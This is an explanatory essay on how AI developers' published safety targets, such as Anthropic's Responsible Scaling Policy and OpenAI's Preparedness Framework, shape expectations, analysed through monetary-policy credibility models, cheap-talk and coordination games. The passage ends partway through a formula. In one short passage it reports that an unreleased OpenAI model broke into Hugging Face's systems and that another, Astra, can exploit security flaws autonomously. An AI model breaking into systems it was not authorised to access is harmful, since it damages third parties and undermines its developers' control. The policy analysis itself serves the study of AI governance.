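# How publishing AI developers' safety targets affects expectations and outcomes

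## What AI developers publish as safety targets

Companies that build large general-purpose AI models publish *safety targets*, which are stated objectives for the safety of their models. They describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection, promise to stop work under certain conditions, set goals with deadlines, or describe how a model should behave. Many of these targets are part of a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Three of the best known frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

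Developers began writing these documents voluntarily, but some governments now require them. The effects of publishing them are uncertain. Publication may help outsiders predict more reliably how a developer will act, or it may raise expectations that don't hold up under strong competition. Rivals may copy a published target or exploit it. Whether publication makes anyone safer is a separate question.

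### From one policy in 2023 to self-graded goals in 2026

Anthropic released the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It rested on the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a named measure if a named capability or risk appears. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gives an example of such a commitment. If a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals them can undo its training to refuse. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it may not deploy or store the model.

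Testing for such an ability is difficult because a decisive experiment would have volunteers build a weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the danger point, but one that does well may or may not be close, which is why some developers leave a safety margin and act early. The scheme's appeal is partly political, because the most burdensome measures apply only if the ability appears, so people who expect dangerous AI next year and people who never expect it can both agree to it. The primer's author helped develop the idea and encouraged companies to adopt it, so this is an advocate's account of its merits.

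OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had similar frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

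In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around goals that it publishes, dates and grades itself, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It revised the text four more times by July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. In August OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, was showing signs of critical hacking ability.

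### Five kinds of statement

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model is Critical if it opens a new kind of threat without ready precedent, which calls for safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), judging that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had cited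 preliminary evidence of this ability as a reason to strengthen its safeguards, so a threshold can change a developer's conduct before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it.

A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. Meta likewise writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Google DeepMind's 2024 text was looser, though a reader who skims will take it for the same promise. Under it, the company would put work on hold *or* add further protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

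Anthropic's online Frontier Safety Roadmap gives the clearest example of a non-binding goal with a target date. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical AI development work and uses AI systems to search them for theft, sabotage or other worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) classes such items as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

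Claude's Constitution, the public document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, specifies how those models are intended to behave. Success is harder to establish for this target than for a project a company can finish, such as logging, because the company can only sample how a model behaves across millions of conversations. Anthropic plans to update the public text within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer version, so people may use a model for some weeks before they can read its specification.

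The last kind of target is a recommendation to the whole industry. Version 3.0 includes a table that lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for all developers. One row covers AI that could help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more uses, identify the worst specific routes to such a weapon, and brief policymakers. It recommends that the industry meet a much stricter standard by arguing convincingly that even well-resourced attackers could neither reliably trick the model out of its refusals nor do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to this stricter standard unilaterally.

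Later in the year, Anthropic's chief executive also put proposed principles for legislation and the company's voluntary actions under separate headings, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One voluntary action is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.

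### One sentence, four readings

A target is an outcome the speaker is trying to achieve. A forecast is what the speaker thinks will happen, and a wrong forecast doesn't mean that anyone failed to try. A report of results describes what has already happened. A binding promise gives someone a claim against the speaker if the speaker breaks it.

Published documents constantly blur the differences between forecasts, targets, reports and promises. In version 3.0, on the subject of weapons made by people with only basic training, Anthropic wrote, "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column". The verb "expect" makes this a forecast, but a reader may fairly take it as a target because Anthropic controls most of what it is forecasting. "Continuously" suggests that Anthropic already meets the criteria, which would make the sentence a report. A customer choosing a supplier could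 easily read it as a promise, even though Anthropic declines to make guarantees in the next clause. If its safeguards later failed, these readers would disagree about whether Anthropic had made a bad prediction, missed a goal, made a false claim or broken a promise.

Developers sometimes publish a target alongside a separate forecast of whether they will meet it. The archive in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal to build an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that would match or beat all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find flaws. The goal has a date and a test of success, and Anthropic added that it had "moderate confidence" of meeting it, which helps readers distinguish an ambitious goal from a likely one. By contrast, the company's Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026) assesses its work under the heading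 "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", which words an aspiration as an achievement.

Precisely worded targets can still be misunderstood. Version 3.0 set one threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the first, according to its list of revisions. The headline of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) suggests a firm plan, but the Roadmap also allows Anthropic to publish an explanation of why it decided against a proposal.

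A voluntary safety commitment may become legally enforceable once it is published. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in September 2026. They pledged internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and board oversight. The pledge is voluntary, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that making it public could let the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, punish a company that fails to keep it. Developers seem aware of the difference between voluntary and binding commitments. OpenAI, for example, has a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations, separate from its Preparedness Framework.

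### Why developers publish, and who reads

Anthropic has given the fullest account of its motives. When it announced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the original policy would be an internal "forcing function", in that a growing organisation would treat safeguards as urgent if it could not launch models without them. It had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. The Roadmap repeats the first two aims and adds the aim of letting policymakers and customers know where safety practice is heading.

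Anthropic says its policy achieved the first aim, because the need to comply pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, which they did within months. That timing is equally consistent with imitation and with a shared response to the same public pressure. Anthropic concedes that its results on persuasion were disappointing. Models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, and this uncertainty weakened the company's case for collective action.

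Different readers can put the same target to different uses:

- **Rivals** may match a target, or treat a promise to pause as a chance to get ahead. Anthropic has also tied some of its own conduct to theirs: if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could bear, it undertakes to make a significant effort to match it.
- **Staff** can use a target to claim budget and people. The Carnegie primer quotes Anthropic on how its security and testing teams had to speed up hiring to be ready for the next threshold. Employees can also report a breach, if the text is clear enough to breach.
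- **Investors** may read delay into a strict target. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) the company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. An investor might mark the company down for that, or decide that it has become less likely to suffer a ruinous accident.
- **Legislators** can copy a framework into law, or conclude that industry has the matter in hand. Duball presents the White House pledge as a sign that the United States will stay with self-regulation.
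- **Customers** may choose a supplier by its targets, or ask for them in contracts.
- **The general public** mostly meets targets through headlines, stripped of their qualifications.

### Precise, vague or internal

A developer with a safety objective has three broad options. The first is to publish the objective precisely, with a measure and perhaps a date. Outsiders can then check whether the developer has met it, but a precise target also invites *gaming*, which means meeting the measured target while neglecting or harming what it was meant to measure. A company that promises a certain score on a test of its filters could train them on that test and leave other ways around them open. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

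Developers more often publish vague targets. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still immature. This argument has merit, since a number chosen in 2023 may not measure anything useful by 2026. But almost any conduct can be consistent with a target that is vague enough.

A developer can also keep its objective internal, as Anthropic does in part. Its staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in overseeing the company, see the full Roadmap, while the public version omits material that might help attackers or reveal intellectual property. Anthropic has good reason to do this, because a detailed public list of security gaps would be a *self-defeating target*, one that becomes harder to achieve, or makes the safety it stands for less likely, once it is published. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*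 (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give training details only to governments, and share information on risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that contribute information in return.

### What it means to stabilise

A published target can have a steadying effect on expectations, on behaviour or on outcomes, and success in one does not guarantee the others.

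Expectations are stable when informed observers broadly agree on what a developer will do and do not change their minds with every piece of news. If their views also stay near the announced target, they are *anchored expectations*. A target destabilises expectations when it widens disagreement, or when people come to rely on it and the developer does not keep to it. A *silent revision* can also destabilise expectations. This is a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. Anthropic has committed to recording changes to its policy in a changelog, which prevents silent revisions only to the extent that the changelog is complete.

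Behaviour is stable when the developer and its rivals keep up their safeguards as competition intensifies, and unstable when a target leads companies to race or to loosen their rules because a rival has. Outcomes are any accidents, misuse and losses of control that occur, and a target stabilises them if it makes severe harm rarer or less extreme.

Anthropic's case for its 2026 rewrite shows how a developer could meet expectations without making the world safer. If a careful developer pauses as promised, it acts consistently and as observers expected. But if less careful companies carry on, they set the pace of development, and the world may be less safe than before. The argument is coherent, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and its strength depends on how rivals actually respond.

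A published safety target may include an *escape clause*, a stated condition under which the developer may loosen a commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to keep, but observers then also have to guess when the developer will invoke it.

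A safety target is *credible* if informed observers expect the developer to act on it even when doing so would set the developer back. The main obstacle to credibility is *time inconsistency*, where a promise worth making today is no longer worth keeping when the time comes. A developer that commits to pausing gains goodwill at once and gives up little while no model is near the threshold. Keeping the commitment is harder once the developer has a finished model and competitors are close behind. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is substantial, because often only a few months separate the leading US companies.

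## When economic models say an announced target is believed

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when the public should believe a central bank that announces low inflation. Once people have agreed wages and loans on that basis, the bank has a reason to let prices rise after all. Several of the economists' results give exact conditions under which the announcement should be believed. These results apply only partly to AI developers, which set their own objectives, compete with one another, and have no agreed measure of safety to report. A central bank, by contrast, usually has a legal mandate, no competitor in issuing its currency, and an inflation rate that anyone can compare with its target.

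### Why honest plans come apart

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that binding a policymaker to a rule can help when people act now on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Before then, the case for rules looked weak. As the economist Stanley Fischer summarises the old view in a 1988 survey, a policymaker with full discretion could always adopt a desirable policy, so a rule could only take options away.

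"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off with no houses there, and the government announces that it will never build dams or levees to protect the area. If people believed this, nobody would move in. But people can foresee that once there are houses on the plain, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the levees. This can happen even if nobody in government is dishonest or short-sighted, because each decision is the best one available at the time.

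A government planning in advance considers how its later policy will affect people's earlier choices. For example, people stay off a flood plain if they expect the government not to build levees there. Once people have made those choices, the government can no longer influence them, so it leaves this effect out of its decision. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice at every date, taking the past as given. They show that a consistent policy matches the best advance plan only if later policy has no influence on earlier choices, or if that influence doesn't affect welfare. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out how surprising it was that this problem arises even when all households are identical. People's complaints about their government would be easy to explain if the ruler were greedy or society were divided.

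A developer's pause commitment is time-inconsistent in the same way. Customers sign contracts, researchers join and legislators hold back a bill partly because of the promise, and they have already made those decisions by the time the model is finished. The parallel is weaker when the decisions are easier to reverse. Homeowners don't take down their houses when the levee policy changes, but a customer can cancel and a legislator can bring the bill back. As long as outsiders can still respond, a developer therefore has less to gain from breaking its promise than a government does once the houses are built.

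### A central bank that is free to choose

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, express the inflation problem as a loss that the central bank tries to keep as small as possible in each period:

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their plans. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b is the benefit from each point of surprise inflation, which can lower unemployment and shrink the real value of government debt.

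People form their expectations before the bank acts, so the bank treats πᵉ as given. An extra point of inflation then does aπ of harm and brings a benefit of b. The bank raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. Its earlier announcement does not affect this choice. People who understand the bank's position will therefore expect b/a whatever it announced, and the bank ends up with that inflation but without the benefit of surprising them.

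With a = 1 and b = 10, and inflation in percentage points, the possibilities are as follows. A negative loss is a gain.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank breaks a promise that people believed | 0 | 10 | −50 |
| A binding rule holds the bank to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bank chooses freely and people foresee it | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The bank would do best if people believed its promise and the bank then broke it. Because people can see this, they don't believe the promise, and the bank ends up with the worst of the three results.

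To apply the model to a developer, one could replace inflation with corner-cutting on safety. The parameter a would then be the expected damage to the company from accidents, and πᵉ would be the amount of corner-cutting that outsiders expect. But inflation raises employment only when it surprises people, while a safety shortcut lets the developer release its AI model sooner even if everyone foresees it.

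In a slightly changed version of the formula, the developer gains b from each unit of corner-cutting, foreseen or not, and loses c for each unit that outsiders expect, because they trust it less. It still picks b/a if it chooses freely, but would pick (b − c)/a if it could bind itself perfectly. With a = 1, b = 10 and c = 4, that means 10 units of corner-cutting under free choice and 6 under a binding promise. So even a developer with complete power to commit may not want to promise full safety, because it doesn't bear all the harm from its accidents.

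Barro and Gordon avoid this problem by assuming that the central bank shares the preferences of a representative member of the public. A central bank's legal mandate is meant to make that assumption roughly true. No such mandate covers an AI developer's safety framework, so a company may fully keep a published promise that was too weak to begin with.

### When reputation is enough

A policymaker without a binding rule may still keep its word to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's simple model of this, people trust the central bank's announcements as long as it does what they expected. If it breaks its word, they expect inflation of b/a in the next period, and then they trust it again.

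In the example above, breaking a zero-inflation promise gains the bank 50 now and loses it 50 in the next period. If the bank values next period's losses at 0.9 of today's (its *discount factor*, written δ), the punishment counts as only 45 today. The bank therefore breaks the promise, and people who foresee this don't believe it. The same holds for any discount factor below one.

A less ambitious promise can survive. As the promised rate rises towards b/a, the bank gains less by breaking its word, and it also has less to lose. The gain falls faster at first, so the two become equal at

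π = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.5% with δ = 0.9 and 3.3% with δ = 0.5. This suggests that an AI developer's promise to delay a release by a month might be credible even if a promise to stop indefinitely is not, because the developer would gain less from breaking the promise to delay.

The punishment in this model is the same for any breach, so a bank that has decided to cheat might as well cheat fully. Similarly, if outsiders treat a late safety report and an unsafe release as equally serious, a developer that has decided to break a commitment will have less reason to stop at a late report.

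What a bank can credibly promise also depends on how long people remember a breach. If a single breach destroyed trust for good, the same bank could credibly promise zero inflation whenever δ was at least 0.5. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to determine how long the punishment lasts. The theory can therefore show what a given loss of reputation would deter, but it can't predict how much reputation a company will lose.

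The same logic gives a condition for a costly *stop rule*, such as a pause commitment. A developer keeps the rule if

G ≤ p·R·δ/(1 − δ)

G is what the developer gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that outsiders notice, and R is the developer's loss in each later period from being trusted less. The factor δ/(1 − δ) adds up the later periods, each counting for less than the one before.

Suppose that G = 30, R = 5 and δ = 0.9. The lost trust is then worth 5 × 9 = 45, so the developer keeps its rule only if p, the chance of being caught, is at least 30/45, or about 0.67. If a rival catches up and the gain from carrying on rises to G = 60, the developer breaks the rule even if it is certain to be caught, because it still gains 60 − 45 = 15. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any company. The table shows how easily the result changes.

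| Case | Value of the lost trust | Lowest p at which the rule holds |
|---|---|---|
| G = 30, R = 5, δ = 0.9 | 45 | 0.67 |
| A rival catches up, so G = 60 | 45 | None |
| G = 60, but a more patient developer, δ = 0.95 | 95 | 0.63 |
| G = 30, but a less patient developer, δ = 0.8 | 20 | None |
| G = 30, δ = 0.9, but trust returns after five periods | 18 | None |

A company that is short of money or about to raise a lot of it probably has a low δ. Barro and Gordon similarly predict that governments discount the future more heavily in wartime and therefore produce more inflation.

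If informed observers expect the rival to catch up next year, they can already see that the developer will break its rule. The rule is therefore not credible today, even if the developer will keep it for months more. Their doubt may also lower R, since a company that people already distrust has less trust to lose.

Reputation disciplines a developer only if outsiders can recognise a breach and respond by taking away something the company values, such as contracts, staff or political goodwill. A central bank's critics can easily recognise a breach by looking up the inflation rate. But Barro and Gordon note that inflation depends partly on events outside a bank's control, so the public will sometimes punish an honest bank. This risk is larger for a developer. The deterrent is the difference between the chance of punishment when the developer cheats and the chance when it doesn't. If outsiders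 wrongly accuse a faithful developer one time in ten, p in the first row of the table would have to be about 0.77.

Better drafting can raise p. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules that people can easily understand, so that a departure is obvious. What the rule covers also matters. *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares rules about an agent's observable actions with rules about outcomes, which also depend on information that only the agent has. "We will finish these tests before release" is a rule about actions, and an auditor can check it. "Nobody will be able to extract dangerous advice" is a rule about an outcome. It is closer to what the public cares about, but a failure may stay hidden for months, and it may be unclear whether negligence or bad luck caused it.

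### What a good escape clause requires

Kydland and Prescott suggest making rules slow and difficult to change, for example by having a law on monetary or fiscal policy take effect only after two years. They leave room for an escape clause by suggesting this "in all but emergency situations".

Barro and Gordon show that a bank with such flexibility should offset inflation in emergencies with negative inflation in quiet periods. In a second version of their model, the benefit of surprise inflation, b, varies. It is high in a war or a recession and low in quiet times. The bank sees the current b before it acts, but people form their expectations earlier. The best rule sets inflation at the difference between the current b and its average, divided by a. If a = 1 and b averages 10, the bank would allow 5% inflation in an emergency where b is 15, and *minus* 5% in a quiet period where b is 5.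 Average inflation is zero, so people expect zero, and the bank can use a surprise when it is most valuable.

Falling prices in quiet times may cause a recession, which the bank would rather avoid at the time. Barro and Gordon describe accepting this risk as biting the bullet, and treat it as an investment in credibility that helps the bank in emergencies. In their model, reputation alone can't enforce the ideal rule, so the best rule people will believe has higher average inflation. Similarly, a developer that wants people to accept the exceptions in its escape clause has to be stricter in ordinary times than it would then like to be.

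Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model attaches an explicit penalty to using the exception. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance. In normal times the penalty outweighs what the government would gain by overruling, so the banker acts independently. After a severe shock, the banker gives way just enough to make overruling not worthwhile. The government therefore never has to use its power, but having it changes policy. Lohmann finds that a moderate penalty is best, because with no penalty the government would run policy itself, and with a prohibitive one the banker would respond too little to a crisis.

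For this to work at an AI company, someone other than the chief executive must decide whether to stop, and overruling that person must bring the company a penalty that management can't waive. A safety committee doesn't meet these conditions if the chief executive can replace its members at will, but a board that has to publish its reasons and face an outside auditor comes closer.

An escape clause can also get a developer to keep a rule by limiting when the rule applies. In the stop-rule example, if the developer exempts itself whenever a rival has caught up, the rule applies only when G = 30, and the developer will keep it if p is at least 0.67. It will then have a perfect record of keeping the rule, but it will never stop in a close race, when companies may be under the most pressure to skip safeguards.

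Outsiders must also be able to check whether the condition has arisen. Under OpenAI's clause, they can partly observe what a rival has released, but whether overall risk would rise is a matter of judgement. If the developer alone makes that judgement, observers can't easily tell a legitimate exception from a breach, and p falls.

### Why a policymaker may prefer to be vague

A policymaker may have reason to avoid clear rules if they help the public detect a breach. Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer (1986) describe a central bank whose desire for high employment changes over time. Only the bank knows how strong that desire is at any moment. The public observes inflation, which reflects both the bank's intention and accidental errors in its control of the economy.

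When inflation is high, the public has to guess whether the central bank wanted it or made a mistake. The larger the bank's usual errors, the more slowly people conclude that its priorities have changed. This delay lets the bank push inflation above what people expect when it values employment most, but inflation is then lower than they expect when it values employment less. The bank can't fool people on average, but it can choose when to surprise them, so it may deliberately choose a less precise way of controlling inflation.

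The result depends heavily on what the bank is assumed to dislike. In Cukierman and Meltzer's model, the bank dislikes the inflation it intends, but not the inflation its errors cause, and it doesn't dislike erratic employment in itself. A bank that disliked instability would lose much more by hiding its intentions, so hiding them would be worthwhile less often.

A developer can get a similar advantage from vague wording if its priorities shift between safety and speed, outsiders can't see the shift, and it is unclear from the text whether a given release breaks the promise. This may even be easier for a developer than for a central bank, which has to control inflation poorly to keep people guessing. A developer can write "appropriate safeguards" and leave the phrase undefined. The main drawback may be that its own safety staff will find it harder to insist on a requirement that nobody can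 state.

But a developer can also be vague because it is honestly uncertain. Microsoft, for example, argues that understanding of the risks is still immature. The bank in Cukierman and Meltzer's model always knows its own aims, so it can't be vague for this reason. If a developer's wording stays vague even as tests improve and the science becomes more settled, a strategic explanation becomes more likely.

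### Observing conduct and observing goals

Faust and Svensson (2001), in *Transparency and Credibility*, found that letting outsiders learn as much as possible about what a policymaker wants can backfire. They model a similar central bank, whose goals the public can't see and has to infer from the results of its policy, and they distinguish two kinds of openness.

One kind of openness is about *intentions*, meaning what the bank was trying to do in a particular period. If the bank explains its errors truthfully, the public can tell accidental inflation from deliberate inflation. Each deliberate increase then does more damage to the bank's reputation, and people expect higher inflation afterwards. The bank therefore deliberately creates less inflation, and its policy moves closer to what is best for society. Faust and Svensson find that full openness of this kind is generally good for society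 but often not in the bank's own interest.

The other is direct observation of the bank's *goals*. If the public could see exactly how much the bank values employment, it would not need to infer this from the bank's behaviour. A month of restraint would then do nothing for the bank's reputation. The bank would lose its reason to hold back, and people would expect it to stop doing so. In the model, this leads to the worst result.

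For an AI developer, the goal is how much it values safety compared with speed and revenue, and the intention is the level of protection it chooses for a particular release. Reports on tests, safeguards and near misses reveal intentions and help outsiders judge whether an incident came from carelessness or bad luck, so the developer has more to gain from being careful. Developers may resist publishing these reports because they make carelessness easier to detect.

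Direct knowledge of a company's goals is much rarer. If a leak proved that a company's directors would always put a release date ahead of a safety test, any later caution would do little for the company's reputation, because everyone would already know its priorities.

The paradox is not an argument against publishing safety targets, because a published target is a company's own description of its goals, and readers still have to check it against what the company does. In Faust and Svensson's model, the public can also respond to what it learns only by changing its expectations. A real regulator that learned of a company's recklessness could impose conditions, and shareholders could replace the directors. Where outsiders have such powers, seeing a company's goals may do more good than harm.

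The model also assumes that the public regularly gets new evidence. Inflation figures come out every month, and the public learns a little about the central bank from each. A severe AI accident may happen once in many years or never, and a long period without one could be due to excellent safeguards or to luck. Reputation can work as it does in the model only if outsiders can learn from more frequent events, such as audits, test results and minor incidents.

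### Words that cost nothing and promises that cost something

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that take no money or effort to make and bind nobody. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants the listener to reach a somewhat different conclusion. They found that the speaker can't convey the exact truth, because if the listener took every statement at face value, the speaker would have a reason to exaggerate. Cheap talk can still convey rough information if the two sides' interests are close enough.

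For example, suppose the safety of a model can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer always wants the public to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. The most informative message can then only be "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". A reader who hears "below" will guess 0.15, and one who hears "above" will guess 0.65. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If its model is less safe than that, the developer prefers to say "below", because "above" would make readers think the model is much safer than it wants them to, and if its model is safer, it prefers to say "above".

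The bad news is the more precise message, because "below 0.3" narrows the possibilities much more than "above 0.3" does. If the developer wanted readers to overestimate safety by 0.25 or more, it could convey nothing, and readers would do best to ignore it. These figures, too, are only an illustration. For cheap talk to be even roughly informative, a developer must prefer that readers judge safety accurately rather than greatly overestimate it. That may be true of a company that fears liability if customers trust a weak safeguard too much, but it is unlikely to be true of one that benefits from every increase in public confidence.

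Some statements made under a safety framework are more than cheap talk. Announcing that a model has reached a capability threshold can commit the company to expensive safeguards, so it is more persuasive than an expression of concern. A claim that the model is still below the threshold deserves more scrutiny because it saves the company money.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how a promise can become more than cheap talk when the stakes are very high. They consider how the United States government, rather than an AI company, could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those countries would not attack first. They identify two ways to make such a promise credible. The government can give others believable evidence that it doesn't want to use AI this way, or it can change its own options so that doing so becomes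 unattractive or impossible.

Patell and Guest consider several kinds of cost that might support such a promise. A *sunk cost* is money spent up front that can't be recovered. It can reveal intentions only if a well-meaning actor is more willing to pay it than one that is pretending. Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs work for a country on course for overwhelming power, since an aggressive country has even more to gain than a well-meaning one from reassuring its rivals and would gladly pay. A cost the country is bound to pay later, whatever it does, has the same weakness.

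An AI developer's spending on safety may be somewhat more informative. A good testing team has lasting value for a company that means to keep its stop rule, because better tests and safeguards shorten any stop. A company that means to ignore the rule gets mainly publicity from the team, but it might still consider that worth the money. Outsiders also can't tell from a budget how a company will use its team's findings.

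*Tying hands* means adding a penalty for breaking a promise later. A public promise does this if audiences will punish the speaker for breaking it. In the stop-rule condition, that punishment is the loss of trust R. A *reducible cost* is a payment that the speaker gets back by keeping the promise. Patell and Guest's example is escrow, in which a country hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks its word. A developer could do the same with a bond. In the case where a rival has caught up and G = 60, if outsiders would notice a breach nine times in ten, the developer's expected loss of trust is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is less than G. A bond of about 22 would make up the difference, given that it too would be forfeited only if the breach were noticed.

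The surest way to change one's options is to remove the harmful one, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. They discuss AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret, unrestricted system existed. Giving an outside body a veto over a company's releases would be a more ordinary step in the same direction, but rivals would have the same doubt about models the company kept for internal use.

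Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, documents that describe how a model should behave, such as Claude's Constitution. They think this would send a signal even if it were fairly easy to get around, and a stronger one if institutional rules made the passage hard to delete. The same reasoning applies to the rest of a specification. If a company can rewrite the document overnight, publishing it reveals something about the company's present intentions but hardly limits what it can do later.

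Two problems recur in their analysis, and both apply to developers. First, power can shift. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country or company that AI has made far richer. In the stop-rule condition, G grows with each generation of models, while R and any bond stay at the level that seemed adequate when the company made its promise. Second, decision-makers can be replaced or change their minds. A sincere promise from today's chief executive reveals little about what a successor would do, or what the same person would do with a much more valuable model ready for release. A bond or an outside veto doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, but it has to become stronger as the stakes rise.

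## How models predict rivals and the public will react

A published safety target can do harm even if everyone believes it, because its effect depends on how people respond, and they respond partly to one another. A legislator may watch how colleagues interpret the target, and a rival developer may speed up because of it. Economists and game theorists have built small mathematical models of such reactions, some about AI and some about central banks or markets. These models help show when a published target would make things better or worse, but they don't measure how real AI companies behave.

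### When everyone watches the same announcement

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each want to match their actions to the facts and also to what everyone else does. An investor, for example, cares about what a company is worth and about what other investors will pay for it. The weight each person puts on matching the others is r, a number between 0 and 1.

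Everyone in the crowd sees the same public signal about the facts, and each person also has a private signal, such as their own research. Both contain random errors. A signal's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its errors, so higher precision means smaller errors. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β.

Someone who cared only about the facts would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), its share of the total precision. But everyone has seen the public signal, so it also helps predict what other people will do. Someone whose own research is more favourable than the public signal will expect others to have less favourable views than their own, and will expect those others to think the same about everybody else. Each further round of this reasoning ends closer to the public signal. People therefore give it more weight than its precision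 justifies, α/[α + β(1 − r)].

Nobody in the model is being irrational. But one person's gain from guessing the crowd correctly is another's loss, so society as a whole benefits only when actions match the facts. Expected welfare, measured in this way, is

welfare = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

A perfect outcome scores zero, and lower scores are worse. The results below use r = 0.75 and β = 10.

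| Precision of the public signal (α) | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.133 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.068 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | −0.041 |

When α = 1, a poor public signal leaves people a third worse off than no public signal would, because they give it about three times the weight it deserves. A precise signal is still very useful, even though people rely on it too heavily.

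The economist Lars Svensson, who also co-wrote the model of central bank openness discussed earlier, thought that readers had drawn the wrong lesson. In a comment under the same main title, Svensson (2006) showed that a small increase in the precision of the public signal does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

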